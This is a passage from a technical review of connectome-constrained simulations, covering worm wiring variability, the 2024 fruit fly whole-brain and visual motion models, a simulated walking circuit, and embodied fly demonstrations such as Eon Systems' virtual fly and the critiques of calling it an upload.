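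Experience may explain some of the wiring differences between worms, but even genetically identical worms raised under the same conditions have different connections. Estimates of how much they differ vary widely. Varshney and colleagues cited earlier work that put the reproducibility of connections above 75%, while Witvliet and colleagues classed 43% of connections as variable.

Brittin, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *A multiscale brain map derived from whole-brain volumetric reconstructions*, offer a model that helps to explain the disagreement. They reconstructed the nerve rings of two worms and treated the left and right sides as separate samples, which gave them four. They first counted which neurons touch each other, since neurons can form synapses only where they touch. In their model, a fraction $f$ of contacts belongs to a core that development aims to produce. Each core contact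 appears in any one sample with probability $p$, and each of the others appears by chance with probability $q$. The share of observed contacts that are missing from at least one of $n$ samples is then

$$
V_n=1-\frac{f\,p^n+(1-f)\,q^n}{1-f(1-p)^n-(1-f)(1-q)^n}
$$

Brittin and colleagues estimated $f$ at 0.44, $p$ at 0.95 and $q$ at 0.25 to 0.3. With $q$ at 0.275, the formula gives the percentage of variable connections as 38% for two samples, 57% for four and 70% for eight. The worms are equally variable in all three cases, but each new sample adds chance contacts and may lack some core contacts. The percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the number of animals compared.

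The figures also depend on what researchers count. Brittin and colleagues left out the smallest 35% of contacts, which were not reproducible but made up only 2% of the total contact area. Witvliet's figure would also be much lower if measured as a share of synapses, because the variable connections are mostly weak. Brittin and colleagues fitted the same model to synapses, using only pairs of neurons that touched in all four samples, and found that a core synaptic connection appears in a given sample about 93% of the time. On this evidence, worms share a reliable core circuit, along with a good deal of variable wiring.

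Some modellers have used the higher figures to justify changing the connectome. *Symmetries and synchronization from whole-neural activity in C. elegans connectome* (2024) searches for the fewest changes to a standard connectome that would explain which neurons synchronize, and treats changes of up to about 50% as acceptable. With that much freedom, a good match is weak evidence that the altered wiring is real. The researchers repeated the procedure with the neurons' labels shuffled, a sensible check on this.

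It is still uncertain whether the variable connections matter for behaviour, though Witvliet and colleagues think they probably do. They found the most variation in the outputs of modulatory neurons and the least in those of motor neurons. Modulatory neurons may not need precisely placed synapses because their chemicals spread. The overall pattern suggests that development is strictest where errors would do the most harm. Degeneracy, as in the crab's pyloric circuit, may make other differences harmless too. But the four contacts between PLM and PVC are a reason not to dismiss a connection because it is small. A direct test would be to record one worm's responses and then map the same worm's wiring, but Zanichelli and colleagues say such paired data are exceptionally rare in any species.

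### Seconds, hours and a lifetime

The error from leaving all this out depends on how long the simulation runs. If a modulator's concentration decays with a time constant of ten minutes, it falls by less than 1% in a five-second run, so a modeller can treat it as constant and include its effect in the synaptic strengths. Creamer and colleagues in effect did this successfully. But the strengths are right only for the state the worms were in during the recordings. The fastest peptide signals also matter even within seconds.

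Over an hour the same modulator would fall by more than 99%, so the model would have to calculate its release and removal. Problems can appear sooner. Morrison and Young's model, for example, failed to reproduce a lasting response to heat. A model without slow chemical changes might simulate crawling, reversing and turning correctly but still get the balance of roaming and dwelling wrong as the worm grew hungry. Adding a few variables for food and arousal might correct much of this, but experimenters would have to measure how each one changes the model's parameters.

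A worm's wiring changes over its life of about two weeks. Witvliet and colleagues counted about 800 connections in the brain at hatching and 2.4 times as many in adults, while the average connection that existed at hatching grew from 1.7 synapses to 6.9. A lifetime simulation would need rules for this growth as well as for learning. Two patterns in the eight brains they studied could help define the growth rules. New connections are more likely where two neurons already share a large area of contact, and a neuron's outputs, but not its inputs, tend to strengthen together.

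Testing such a simulation would be even harder. Zanichelli and colleagues describe several sets of recordings from freely moving worms, and sessions in the largest set lasted 16 minutes each, less than a thousandth of the animal's life. Experimenters can image the same worm repeatedly over several days, but only for a few hours in total. They could compare the simulated behaviour with a real worm's over its lifetime, but they could check the simulated neural activity only against brief recordings.

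## The fly brain models of 2024

Two models of the fruit fly's brain appeared in *Nature* in the autumn of 2024. Neither includes neuromodulation or learning, yet both made predictions about individual cell types that match experiments. They handle unmeasured parameters in opposite ways. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated almost the whole brain, gave every neuron the same properties and adjusted a single parameter. Lappalainen and colleagues simulated only the pathways that detect visual motion, and trained 734 parameters until the network could detect it.

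| | Whole-brain model | Visual motion model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 127,400 | 45,669, of 64 types |
| Source of the wiring | FlyWire map of one brain | Local maps of the optic lobe, repeated across the eye |
| Model neuron | Leaky integrate-and-fire, identical for every cell | Non-spiking, with its own resting level and time constant for each type |
| Signs of synapses | Transmitters predicted from micrographs | Mostly from gene expression |
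| Strength per synapse | The same everywhere | One trained value for each pair of connected types |
| Free parameters | 1 | 734 |
| Data used to set them | One motor neuron's response to sugar | Motion in clips from an animated film |

### One weight for every synapse

In the whole-brain model, each neuron has a voltage $v_i$ and an input variable $g_i$, both in millivolts:

$$
T\frac{dv_i}{dt}=g_i-(v_i-V_{\text{rest}}),\qquad \tau\frac{dg_i}{dt}=-g_i
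$$

When neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ changes 1.8 milliseconds later by

$$
\Delta g_i=\sigma_j\,n_{ij}\,W
$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ onto $i$, $\sigma_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ excites and −1 if it inhibits, and $W$ is the weight of one synapse. The resting voltage is −52 millivolts. A neuron that reaches −45 fires, returns to −52 and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. The membrane time constant $T$ is 20 milliseconds and the synaptic time constant $\tau$ is 5. These values come from earlier fly models and electrical recordings, and every neuron has the same ones.

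Shiu and colleagues chose only $W$ themselves. They set it to 0.275 millivolts, so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the feeding tube that a hungry fly extends when it tastes sugar. The fitting therefore produced MN9's response to sugar, but it did not determine the signal's route through the brain.

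The gap between rest and threshold is 7 millivolts, so it might seem that 26 synapses acting at once would fire a neuron (7 divided by 0.275 is 25.5). But a spike adds 0.275 millivolts to $g$, not to the voltage, and $g$ decays before the voltage can catch up. If $N$ excitatory synapses act together on a resting neuron, its voltage rises above rest by

$$
u(t)=NW\,\frac{\tau}{T-\tau}\left(e^{-t/T}-e^{-t/\tau}\right)
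$$

This peaks at $0.157\,NW$ after 9.2 milliseconds. Setting the peak equal to 7 millivolts gives $N\approx162$. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran the same equations on the newer BANC map and also put $N$ at roughly 160.

Few pairs of neurons share that many synapses. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) report that most connections in the model have a weight below 100 synapses, although the largest exceed 1,800. A single spike therefore seldom makes another neuron fire. A neuron usually needs input from several active partners, or from one that fires repeatedly. For example, 51 synapses each carrying 100 spikes a second keep a neuron's average voltage at threshold.

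The signs come from software that predicts the transmitter at each release site from its appearance in the micrographs. Shiu and colleagues treated a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its sites appeared to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. The excitatory group includes the about 7% of neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, whose real effects are often slower and more varied.

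Every neuron in the model has a baseline firing rate of zero, so nothing happens until someone stimulates it. Shiu and colleagues fed random spikes into chosen sensory neurons, simulated one second of activity 30 times, and averaged the results. Each simulated second took about five minutes on one processor thread. Speed is not the obstacle here either, because Wang and colleagues later ran the model orders of magnitude faster on 12 Loihi 2 chips.

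### From sugar to the proboscis

When the sugar-sensing neurons fired 10 times a second, 45 neurons in the model responded, and at 200 times a second 455 did, which is under 0.4% of the brain's neurons. Sugar on one side activated the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly, which fits the way a fly bends its proboscis towards food.

Earlier experiments had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight could each activate MN9 alone. The model was less successful at showing which cells the fly needs. Silencing experiments had identified five of the ten as necessary for this response to sugar. In the model, silencing three of those five reduced MN9's firing by more than 20%, and silencing a fourth had a smaller effect.

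Shiu and colleagues then shuffled the connection weights. Sugar activated MN9 in all the simulations with the real weights but in only one of 100 with shuffled weights. The response therefore depends on the particular wiring, although the comparison somewhat favours the real wiring because they had chosen $W$ to make it respond.

A broader test used a collection of fly strains in which light can activate one cell type at a time. The collection covers 138 types in the brain's feeding region, and the researchers found 106 of these in FlyWire. They activated each type in ten flies and watched for the movement that MN9 causes. In the model, they made the same cells fire 50 times a second and counted any activity in MN9 as a prediction that the fly would respond.

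| | Flies responded | Flies did not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a response | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no response | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, an accuracy of 95%, but answering "no" for every type would have scored 87%, because 92 of them do not move the proboscis. The positive cases are more informative. The model found 10 of the 14 types that cause the movement, with one false alarm, whereas 11 types picked at random would include between one and two of them on average. The result also depends on how strongly the modeller drives the cells. At 200 spikes a second, the model produced five more false alarms.

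Across all their experiments, Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% were correct. Excluding the screen, 84% were correct. If the screen supplied 106 of the 164, the model got about 49 of the other 58 right. Those 58 measure its ability better because a smaller share of them are easy negatives.

Some of these predictions were new. Ir94e taste neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, and biologists had suggested that activating them attracts flies. The model predicted that these neurons would instead inhibit MN9, though not enough to overcome a strong sugar signal. When Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons with light in living flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis to a weak sugar solution, but a strong solution still triggered the response. Activating the bitter-sensing neurons blocked the response to both solutions, also as predicted.

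The model also predicted which cell types a thirsty fly needs in order to drink. Silencing the cells in flies confirmed the prediction for five of the six types marked as necessary and four of the five marked as unnecessary.

A second circuit, which makes the fly groom its antennae, provided the clearest case of a simulation predicting activity better than a synapse count. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antenna, JO-CE and JO-F, make 103 and 78 synapses onto an interneuron called aBN1, so one would expect both to excite it. In the model only JO-CE did so strongly, and calcium imaging of living flies showed the same. The reason may be that JO-F also excites three inhibitory neurons that connect to aBN1 and cancel JO-F's direct effect. When Shiu and colleagues silenced those three neurons in the model, JO-F could activate aBN1, but they had not yet tested this explanation in flies.

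Zanichelli and colleagues describe a companion study in which Sapkal and colleagues used the model to find separate mechanisms that stop a walking fly in different situations.

### Silent neurons, peptides and electrical synapses

The model's most predictable failures involve inhibition. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis but has no effect in the model. Phantom appears to inhibit a cell called Scapula, which inhibits Roundup, a cell that strongly influences MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Scapula normally suppresses Roundup until Phantom inhibits Scapula. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Any circuit that works by releasing neurons from constant inhibition will fail in the model for the same reason.

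Random input to every neuron can supply the missing background activity, but it can also mask the response to a stimulus. In the BANC model by Minnick and colleagues, sugar no longer had a clear effect on MN9 when each neuron received only two extra input spikes a second. The background activity did reveal some inhibition that cannot be seen in a silent network. For example, the left steering neuron DNa01 now reduced activity in the leg motor neurons on its own side. Background activity in a living brain is not random, so a realistic version would probably require recordings of which neurons are active at rest.

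The model was wrong about Usnea, another cell type, for a different reason. Flies need Usnea to respond to sugar, but the model predicted that it was neither necessary nor sufficient for that response. Shiu and colleagues suspected a neuropeptide, so they reduced the activity of *Amontillado*, a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, in Usnea alone. The flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. This suggests that Usnea's main signal does not travel through its synapses, though it doesn't identify the peptide or its target.

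Errors in synaptic strength mattered less than errors in sign. Shiu and colleagues raised and lowered $W$ by 30%, adjusting the sensory input to compensate, and accuracy fell from 91% to 88% and 85%. Raising or lowering the strength of inhibition by half reduced accuracy by two or three percentage points. But when they treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter taste no longer inhibited the proboscis, and the false-alarm rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%. Most of the tests check only whether a neuron responds or whether its firing goes up or down, so they tolerate errors in strength. A test of exact firing rates would be much harder to pass, and Shiu and colleagues say that the model's absolute rates are unlikely to be accurate.

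Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, rebuilt the model on a later version of FlyWire and checked it against 13 of the original results. The rebuilt model reproduced eight fully and three partly, and failed on two. It was not an exact repeat, because it dropped all connections of fewer than five synapses and reversed the signs of 44 neurons. Asis also ran five of the checks with the original weights and signs, and the model passed four.

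The one fitted number, $W$, may not work for another map. In the BANC model of Minnick and colleagues, sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second did not activate MN9, and at 200 they produced only 1.9 spikes a second. Water had no effect. The two maps come from different flies and were made with different software, which may not detect synapses equally well. For some cells, BANC records only about a fifth as many output synapses as an earlier map. If the software finds fewer synapses, the same $W$ makes every connection weaker.

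Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with known roles, and seven met all their criteria. One failure has a clear anatomical cause. The giant fibre, which triggers the fly's escape jump, drives a leg motor neuron largely through gap junctions. It has only 13 chemical synapses onto that neuron, counting both sides of the body, and could not activate it in the model. The giant fibre did activate the neuron when the researchers added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side to stand in for the gap junctions.

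Smell was a larger problem. In a living fly, an odour activates about 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which encode odours in the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells. In the BANC model, Minnick and colleagues found that two very different odours each activated 68% of these cells, mostly the same ones. Asis found a similar problem in FlyWire. Both traced it to excitatory neurons that link the odour channels at an earlier stage. In the fly, some of this excitation passes through electrical synapses, which the models can only represent as chemical ones. Minnick and colleagues cut the output of these neurons to 15% of its original strength. Asis made their output inhibitory, and then had to make another set of connections eight times stronger to get enough Kenyon cells to respond. Both changes make the odour code more realistic, but neither is based on measurements of the synapses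 they alter.

Every synapse in the original model has a fixed weight, so the model cannot learn. Asis added a rule under which dopamine weakens the synapses from active Kenyon cells to the neurons they drive. After 30 pairings of an odour with a simulated punishment, the neurons that promote approach almost stopped responding to the odour. The map determined which Kenyon cells the odour activated, but the learning rule and the punishment signal had to come from outside the map.

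### Training in place of measurement

Lappalainen and colleagues used knowledge of the circuit's function in place of measurements. Flies use the motion pathways of the optic lobe to detect how the visual scene is moving. If the wiring allows only a few ways of doing this, a network with the same wiring, trained to detect motion, might learn to do it the way the fly does.

They built the wiring from two partial reconstructions of the optic lobe, which is made up of hundreds of similar columns, each serving one small part of the visual field. They assumed that all columns are wired alike and repeated the local pattern over 721 of them. The voltage $V_i$ of each neuron follows

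$$
\tau_{a}\frac{dV_i}{dt}=-V_i+V^{\text{rest}}_{a}+\sum_j \alpha_{ab}\,\sigma_{ab}\,N_{ij}\,\max(0,V_j)+e_i
$$

where $a$ is the type of neuron $i$ and $b$ is the type of neuron $j$. The connectome supplies the synapse count $N_{ij}$, and the sign $\sigma_{ab}$ comes mainly from data on which transmitter and receptor genes each type uses. The light input $e_i$ reaches only the photoreceptors. Neurons do not spike in this model, which suits the early visual system, where many real neurons don't either.

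Training sets the remaining parameters, which are a time constant $\tau_a$ and a resting level $V^{\text{rest}}_a$ for each cell type, and a strength per synapse $\alpha_{ab}$ for each pair of connected types. The cell type CT1 counts as two because its parts behave almost independently. There are 65 time constants, 65 resting levels and 604 strengths, for a total of 734 trained parameters.

An unconstrained network of this size would have about 2.2 billion parameters to learn. Treating all columns as identical reduces this to 3 million, and allowing only connections between nearby columns reduces it to 385,000. Using the connectome to determine which cell types connect leaves about 55,000, and taking relative connection strengths from its synapse counts leaves 734. The regularity of the eye therefore accounts for much of this reduction, and most brain regions are less regular.

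The training material was *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the true motion at every point of every frame is available. Each training step had four parts:

1. The network received a clip of 19 frames, less than a second of film, through its simulated photoreceptors.
2. A small additional network, the decoder, read the activity of 34 cell types and estimated the motion across the image.
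3. The program compared this estimate with the true motion.
4. It then changed the network's parameters and the decoder's slightly, in the direction that reduced the error.

After about 250,000 training steps, the network could estimate motion in clips it had not trained on. Detecting motion requires comparing past and present, and the simulated neurons must make that comparison because the decoder receives their activity from only one instant. This is true even though the decoder has 7,427 trained parameters, ten times as many as the model of the fly.

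### Predictions about visual neurons

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks with the same wiring on the same task, without using recordings from flies. They then gave the networks the flashes and moving edges that experimenters had shown to flies, and compared the networks' responses with those reported in 26 studies.

The first comparison was whether a cell responds more to light getting brighter (ON) or darker (OFF). Experimenters had established this for 32 of the cell types. The median prediction across the networks was right for all 32, and the network with the lowest error on the motion task was right for 30. Training contributed little to this result, however, because networks with the same wiring and signs but random values for the unknown parameters also predicted the preference well.

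Detecting the direction of motion did require training. Two families of neurons, T4 and T5, are the first in the fly's visual system to respond selectively to direction. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and each family has a subtype for each of four directions. The trained networks correctly predicted both these responses and the lack of direction selectivity in the cells that feed T4 and T5. They also reproduced many details, such as the size of the area to which each input cell responds. However, they wrongly predicted that a small flash of light would excite Tm4, one of those input cells. In the fly, the flash inhibits it.

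Lappalainen and colleagues also trained networks with only some of the anatomical data. Networks given only which cell types connect made poor predictions. With the correct signs, the networks predicted ON and OFF preferences well. Data on which individual cells connect were enough to predict that T4 and T5 cells are selective for direction, but predicting *which* direction also required the synapse counts. So the counts contain useful information about connection strength, at least for comparing connections between the same two cell types.

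They suggest that the method worked partly because the circuit is sparsely connected, which leaves fewer connection strengths to guess. To test this, they trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, treated these as the brains to be explained, and trained new networks that shared only their connections and the sign of each connection. The activity of matching neurons in the two networks had a median correlation of 0.85 when each neuron had 10% of the possible connections, and 0.38 when it had 80%. When the new networks were also given rough estimates of the strengths, each off by up to half, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density. This suggests that even an imprecise method for measuring synaptic strength would be valuable. However, as in Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's test, both networks in each pair used the same equations.

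### Different solutions with the same wiring

The two groups of networks described earlier, whose T4c cells prefer opposite directions, are not the only solutions. In a third group, T4c has no preferred direction:

| Preferred direction of T4c | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Upward, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Downward | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

A network can do well with its T4c cells reversed because the decoder learns to interpret whatever signals it gets.

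The difference between the upward and downward groups comes from two of T4c's inputs, Mi4 and Mi9, which inhibit it from opposite sides. In the fly, Mi4 responds to brightening and lies on the upper side. A bright edge moving upwards excites T4c through the centre before it triggers inhibition from Mi4, which arrives too late to prevent the response. A bright edge moving downwards reaches Mi4 first, so the delayed inhibition arrives at about the same time as the excitation and cancels much of it. In the networks with the reversed preference, Mi4 and Mi9 have swapped their responses to light and dark, so the inhibition comes from the other side.

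A recording from T4c therefore does more than pick out the right group, because the networks that remain also predict Mi4 and Mi9 correctly.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured the preferred directions of all eight T4 and T5 subtypes in each of the 50 released networks. Of the 400 directions, 190 were within 45 degrees of the fly's. Random directions would have produced about 100 matches, so the networks had learned something about the fly, but more than half of the directions were wrong. In the ten networks with the lowest listed error, 51 of 80 were right. The ensemble results are much better than those of individual networks because they use medians and focus on the best-performing networks.

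Choosing between networks by their task error may not be reliable. Lappalainen and colleagues proposed this method after finding that networks with lower task error tended to have more realistic direction selectivity ($r=0.60$). *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, a 2026 preprint, reports that the method does not hold up well when the training is repeated. New sets of networks performed about equally well on the task, but the group with the lowest error did not reliably match the recorded responses. This is not surprising when the differences are as small as those for T4c.

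The choice of task is another assumption. Pei, Lappalainen and colleagues found in *Task choice influences single-neuron tuning predictions in connectome-constrained modeling* (2024) that training on a different task changes the model's predictions for individual neurons. A fly also uses its optic lobe for much more than estimating motion.

Training networks on the correct answer may remove some of the fly's own behaviour. Flies turn when they see a stationary pattern of repeated dark-to-light gradients, as if it were moving, and this illusion depends on T4 and T5. Dhawan showed the 50 networks two mirror-image versions of the pattern. Three networks responded like a fly to each version, but none did so to both. Training a network to output no motion for a still image would plausibly suppress the illusion, though Dhawan's experiments do not establish that this is the cause.

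### Which circuits suit these methods

The whole-brain model does best when a signal passes from known sensory neurons through a few layers of chemical synapses to a known output, in a circuit that is otherwise quiet. The feeding and antennal grooming circuits both work this way. The review *Connectomes* (2026) argues that such simple model neurons limit predictions to populations of cells. This seems too pessimistic for these circuits, since the model correctly predicted the behaviour of aBN1, a single neuron on each side of the brain. The warning is fair for circuits that depend on ongoing activity, gap junctions, neuromodulators or exact timing.

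Task training requires a circuit whose function can be specified as a training target and whose cells belong to a small number of repeated types. The fly's visual system is close to ideal. Most central brain regions have no training data equivalent to the film clips, because nobody can specify the correct output for every input. The worm's nervous system lacks repeated cell types, and no single task describes what it does.

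Neither model is an emulation. The whole-brain model comes closer in one respect, because it often predicts the effects of activating or silencing a particular neuron, which is a test of internal causes. Within the feeding circuit, it may well capture many of the right causes at the coarse level of which cells drive which. But it gets Phantom and Usnea wrong because it lacks the causes that matter there. *Connectomes* describes a simulation of this kind as "a twin of the wiring, run under assumed dynamics in a single state". The model's 127,400 neurons are about 91% of the fly's brain, enough for the 90% threshold in Zanichelli's report, but the report's minimal emulation must also distinguish diverse cell types, and this model distinguishes only excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Later projects that connect such models to simulated bodies have the same gaps.

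The visual networks fail the definition more directly. Networks whose T4c cells prefer opposite directions estimate motion almost equally well, but they cannot all do it the way the fly does. The networks with the correct preference could be the start of an emulation of one pathway, at the level of how each cell type responds. However, a modeller needs recordings from the fly to identify those networks, and training was supposed to replace such recordings.

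## Fly connectomes run inside simulated bodies

In the 2024 brain models, the experimenters chose the sensory input in advance, but a living fly's input depends partly on its own movements. This feedback can correct a small error in a movement or make it worse, and a model without a body cannot show which.

To study walking, Salil Bidaye's group at the Max Planck Florida Institute for Neuroscience used light to activate descending neurons in headless flies. These neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. According to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026), the legs kept up a rhythm on slippery ground, in mid-air and even after the researchers had amputated their lower parts. But the flies needed their sense of leg position to slow down. The group's preprint, *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila*,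 adds that load signals from contact with the ground are critical for shaping each step. A model of the nerve cord alone could therefore produce the right rhythm but fail to slow down or shape each step correctly.

Connecting a model nervous system to a body requires two translations. The first turns the surroundings into activity in sensory neurons, for example by specifying how many spikes a second an odour produces in each receptor neuron. The second turns the spikes of motor neurons into forces at the joints. A connectome contains neither, so modellers write the translations by hand or train a program to do it. Training is risky because the program may learn to produce the behaviour itself. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that one group trained such a program to make a fly's body walk with a worm's connectome as its brain.

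### A walking rhythm in the nerve cord

Neuroscientists had long assumed that animals have a central pattern generator for walking, a circuit that turns a steady command into a rhythm, but nobody had identified its neurons in any species. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, searched for it by simulating the part of the nerve cord that controls the front legs. Their model has no body. It contains 4,604 neurons, and the firing rate $r_i$ of each follows

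$$
\tau_i\frac{dr_i}{dt}=-r_i+\left[r^{\max}_i\tanh\!\left(\frac{a_i}{r^{\max}_i}\Bigl(I_i+b\sum_j w_{ij}r_j-\theta_i\Bigr)\right)\right]_+
$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the signed synapse count, $I_i$ is outside input and $b$ is a single scale factor. The brackets with the plus sign set negative values to zero. Each neuron has a time constant $\tau_i$, a gain $a_i$, a threshold $\theta_i$ and a maximum rate $r^{\max}_i$, which makes 18,416 unmeasured numbers in all. Pugliese and colleagues did not fit these numbers. They drew them at random from plausible ranges and repeated each simulation many times, so that no result would depend on one lucky choice.

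The researchers activated each of 933 excitatory descending neurons in the model in turn and scored the regularity of the leg motor neurons' activity from 0 to 1. Only 37 scored above 0.5. Two types, DNg100 and DNb08, were among the highest. Biologists already knew that DNg100 makes headless flies walk. The model predicted the effect of DNb08, and when the researchers activated it with light in living flies, the legs moved rhythmically. The model also predicted that stimulating DNg100 more strongly would speed up the rhythm, and headless flies did step faster when brighter light was used to activate it.

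To find the source of the rhythm, they silenced one interneuron at a time and removed it for good if the rhythm continued. In 62% of 1,024 attempts, this left the same three neurons, E1, E2 and I1. DNg100 excites E1, which excites E2, which excites I1. I1 then inhibits both E1 and E2 until its own input fades and the cycle starts again.

A simplified ring shows what the wiring contributes here. Suppose that I1 inhibits only E1, that all three neurons have the same time constant $\tau$, and that $K$ is the product of the three connection strengths. Each neuron delays the signal, and a lasting rhythm requires the delays to add up to half a cycle, so that inhibition arrives when it reinforces the swing. This happens at the frequency

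$$
f=\frac{\sqrt3}{2\pi\tau}
$$

and the rhythm persists only if $K$ is at least 8. With $\tau$ at 20 milliseconds, $f$ is about 14 cycles a second, within the real fly's range of roughly 7 to 15 steps a second. Doubling $\tau$ halves the frequency. The wiring therefore explains why there is a rhythm, but the assumed time constants set its speed, as Pugliese and colleagues also found in the full model. The match with real stepping is weaker evidence than the discovery of the circuit.

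None of the model neurons can produce bursts on its own, so this rhythm depends on connections much more than the crab's pyloric rhythm does. The rhythm persisted despite random changes of up to 10% in the synapse counts, about the uncertainty in the maps. But the timing between the left and right legs was inconsistent, and many motor neurons stayed silent. Bidaye's group traced a five-neuron circuit that shares one neuron with the three-neuron circuit. The group also found neurons that inhibit the matching circuit on the other side of the body, which could make the left and right legs alternate.

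### Eon Systems' fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to groom itself and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company joined existing models of the brain and body. The brain is the one that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, and Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a fly. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

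1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg or the proboscis activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates 15 milliseconds of activity.
3. A program reads a few neurons that the team chose by hand. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, a group of descending neurons triggers grooming, and the motor neuron MN9 triggers feeding.
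4. Controllers in the body carry out these commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

The fourth step produces most of what a viewer sees. Eon's walking controllers learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model only has to supply a speed and a direction. The FlyWire map doesn't include the nerve cord, and nothing in the simulation corresponds to the circuit that Pugliese and colleagues found. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon uses a handful of them.

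*We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), by Eon's chief executive, called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". That figure matches the share of predictions that Shiu and colleagues' brain model got right in 2024, before it had a body. In its technical account, published two days later, Eon gave no accuracy figure for the embodied fly. It described the activity in the visual system as somewhat "decorative", because it has little influence on behaviour, and acknowledged that the team chose the links between brain and body somewhat arbitrarily. Eon also said that learning, hormones and internal state were largely missing, and cautioned against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can reproduce an animal's full range of behaviour. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin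 or an embodied model.

The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if the brain model were replaced by a short script that made the simulated fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. This is a fair criticism of the video as evidence, though it doesn't show that the brain model contributes nothing. Experiments had already supported the model's sugar and grooming pathways in 2024, and those pathways still connect the senses to the commands. Eon could have tested their contribution by scrambling the connectome, or by silencing neurons that real flies need for these behaviours. Andregg told The Verge that uploading comes in levels. The essay replies that by this standard Shiu's brain model was already a partial upload in 2024.

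A second wave of demonstrations followed in September 2026, when HHMI Janelia and Google released the map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord. One programmer used frames from the game Doom to stimulate the model's sensory neurons, turned its activity into game controls, and activated two dopamine cells whenever the player took damage (Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026)). Another connected the map to Super Mario 64, where Mario repeatedly ran into walls. The builder of a small walking robot fed signals from its motion sensors back to the model's senses of balance and leg position, which the Doom and Mario projects do not do (*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026)). Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations with available source code and concluded that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that plays the rhythm game Beat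 Saber, for example, was overtrained on one track and makes little use of what it sees. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, which in Mineault's view makes the connectome "beside the point".

### A brain and nerve cord without training

Minnick and colleagues avoided this problem in October 2026 by not training their model. They built a network of 172,433 model neurons from the female BANC map, which includes the nerve cord, and kept every parameter at the value Shiu and colleagues had used. The total includes 6,404 glia and other non-neuronal cells, but these have almost no synapses. Two fixed rules connect the network to NeuroMechFly's simulated body every 50 milliseconds.

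The input rule compares the odour intensity on the left and right of the head, $L$ and $R$:

$$
a=\frac{L-R}{(L+R)/2}
$$

It limits $a$ to between −1 and 1, then makes the smell neurons of the left antenna fire $120+80a$ times a second and those of the right antenna $120-80a$ times. The two rates always add up to 240, so the network receives no information about how strong the odour is. Darkness in the upper part of each eye's view drives the neurons that detect approaching objects.

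The output rule starts with the leg motor neurons. The more spikes a leg's motor neurons produce, the longer that leg's stride, while a ready-made controller supplies the stepping pattern. To steer, the rule shortens the strides on one side. It reads the mushroom body's output neurons, which in a fly help to determine whether an odour attracts or repels, and calculates a "valence":

$$
v=\frac{n_+-n_-}{37.35}
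$$

Here $n_+$ is the number of spikes in 50 milliseconds from 75 neurons that promote approach, and $n_-$ is the number from 25 that promote avoidance. If $v$ is positive, the rule multiplies the strides on the side with the stronger odour by

$$
s=1-0.8\,|e|\,v
$$

but never by less than 0.3. The fly then turns towards the odour. If $v$ is negative, the rule shortens the strides on the other side and the fly turns away. The quantity $e$ depends on the difference between $L$ and $R$, and its size is close to 1 even when they differ by only half a percent.

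### Which pathways worked

Before using the body, Minnick and colleagues tested the 15 known pathways mentioned earlier. To pass, a pathway had to activate its target, fail to activate it in a rewired control, and meet a criterion for the animal's behaviour they had written down in advance. The seven that passed were sugar, bitter taste, two versions of the visual escape pathway, two types of steering neuron and a grooming command.

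The passes for the two steering neuron types are doubtful. In a living fly, activating DNa02 on one side shortens the strides on that side, so the fly turns towards it. The silent network has no activity to reduce, and activating DNa02 instead increased the drive to the legs on its own side. This met the written criterion but would turn the simulated body the wrong way. PFL3, the other steering type, has the same problem, so only five of the 15 pathways passed without it.

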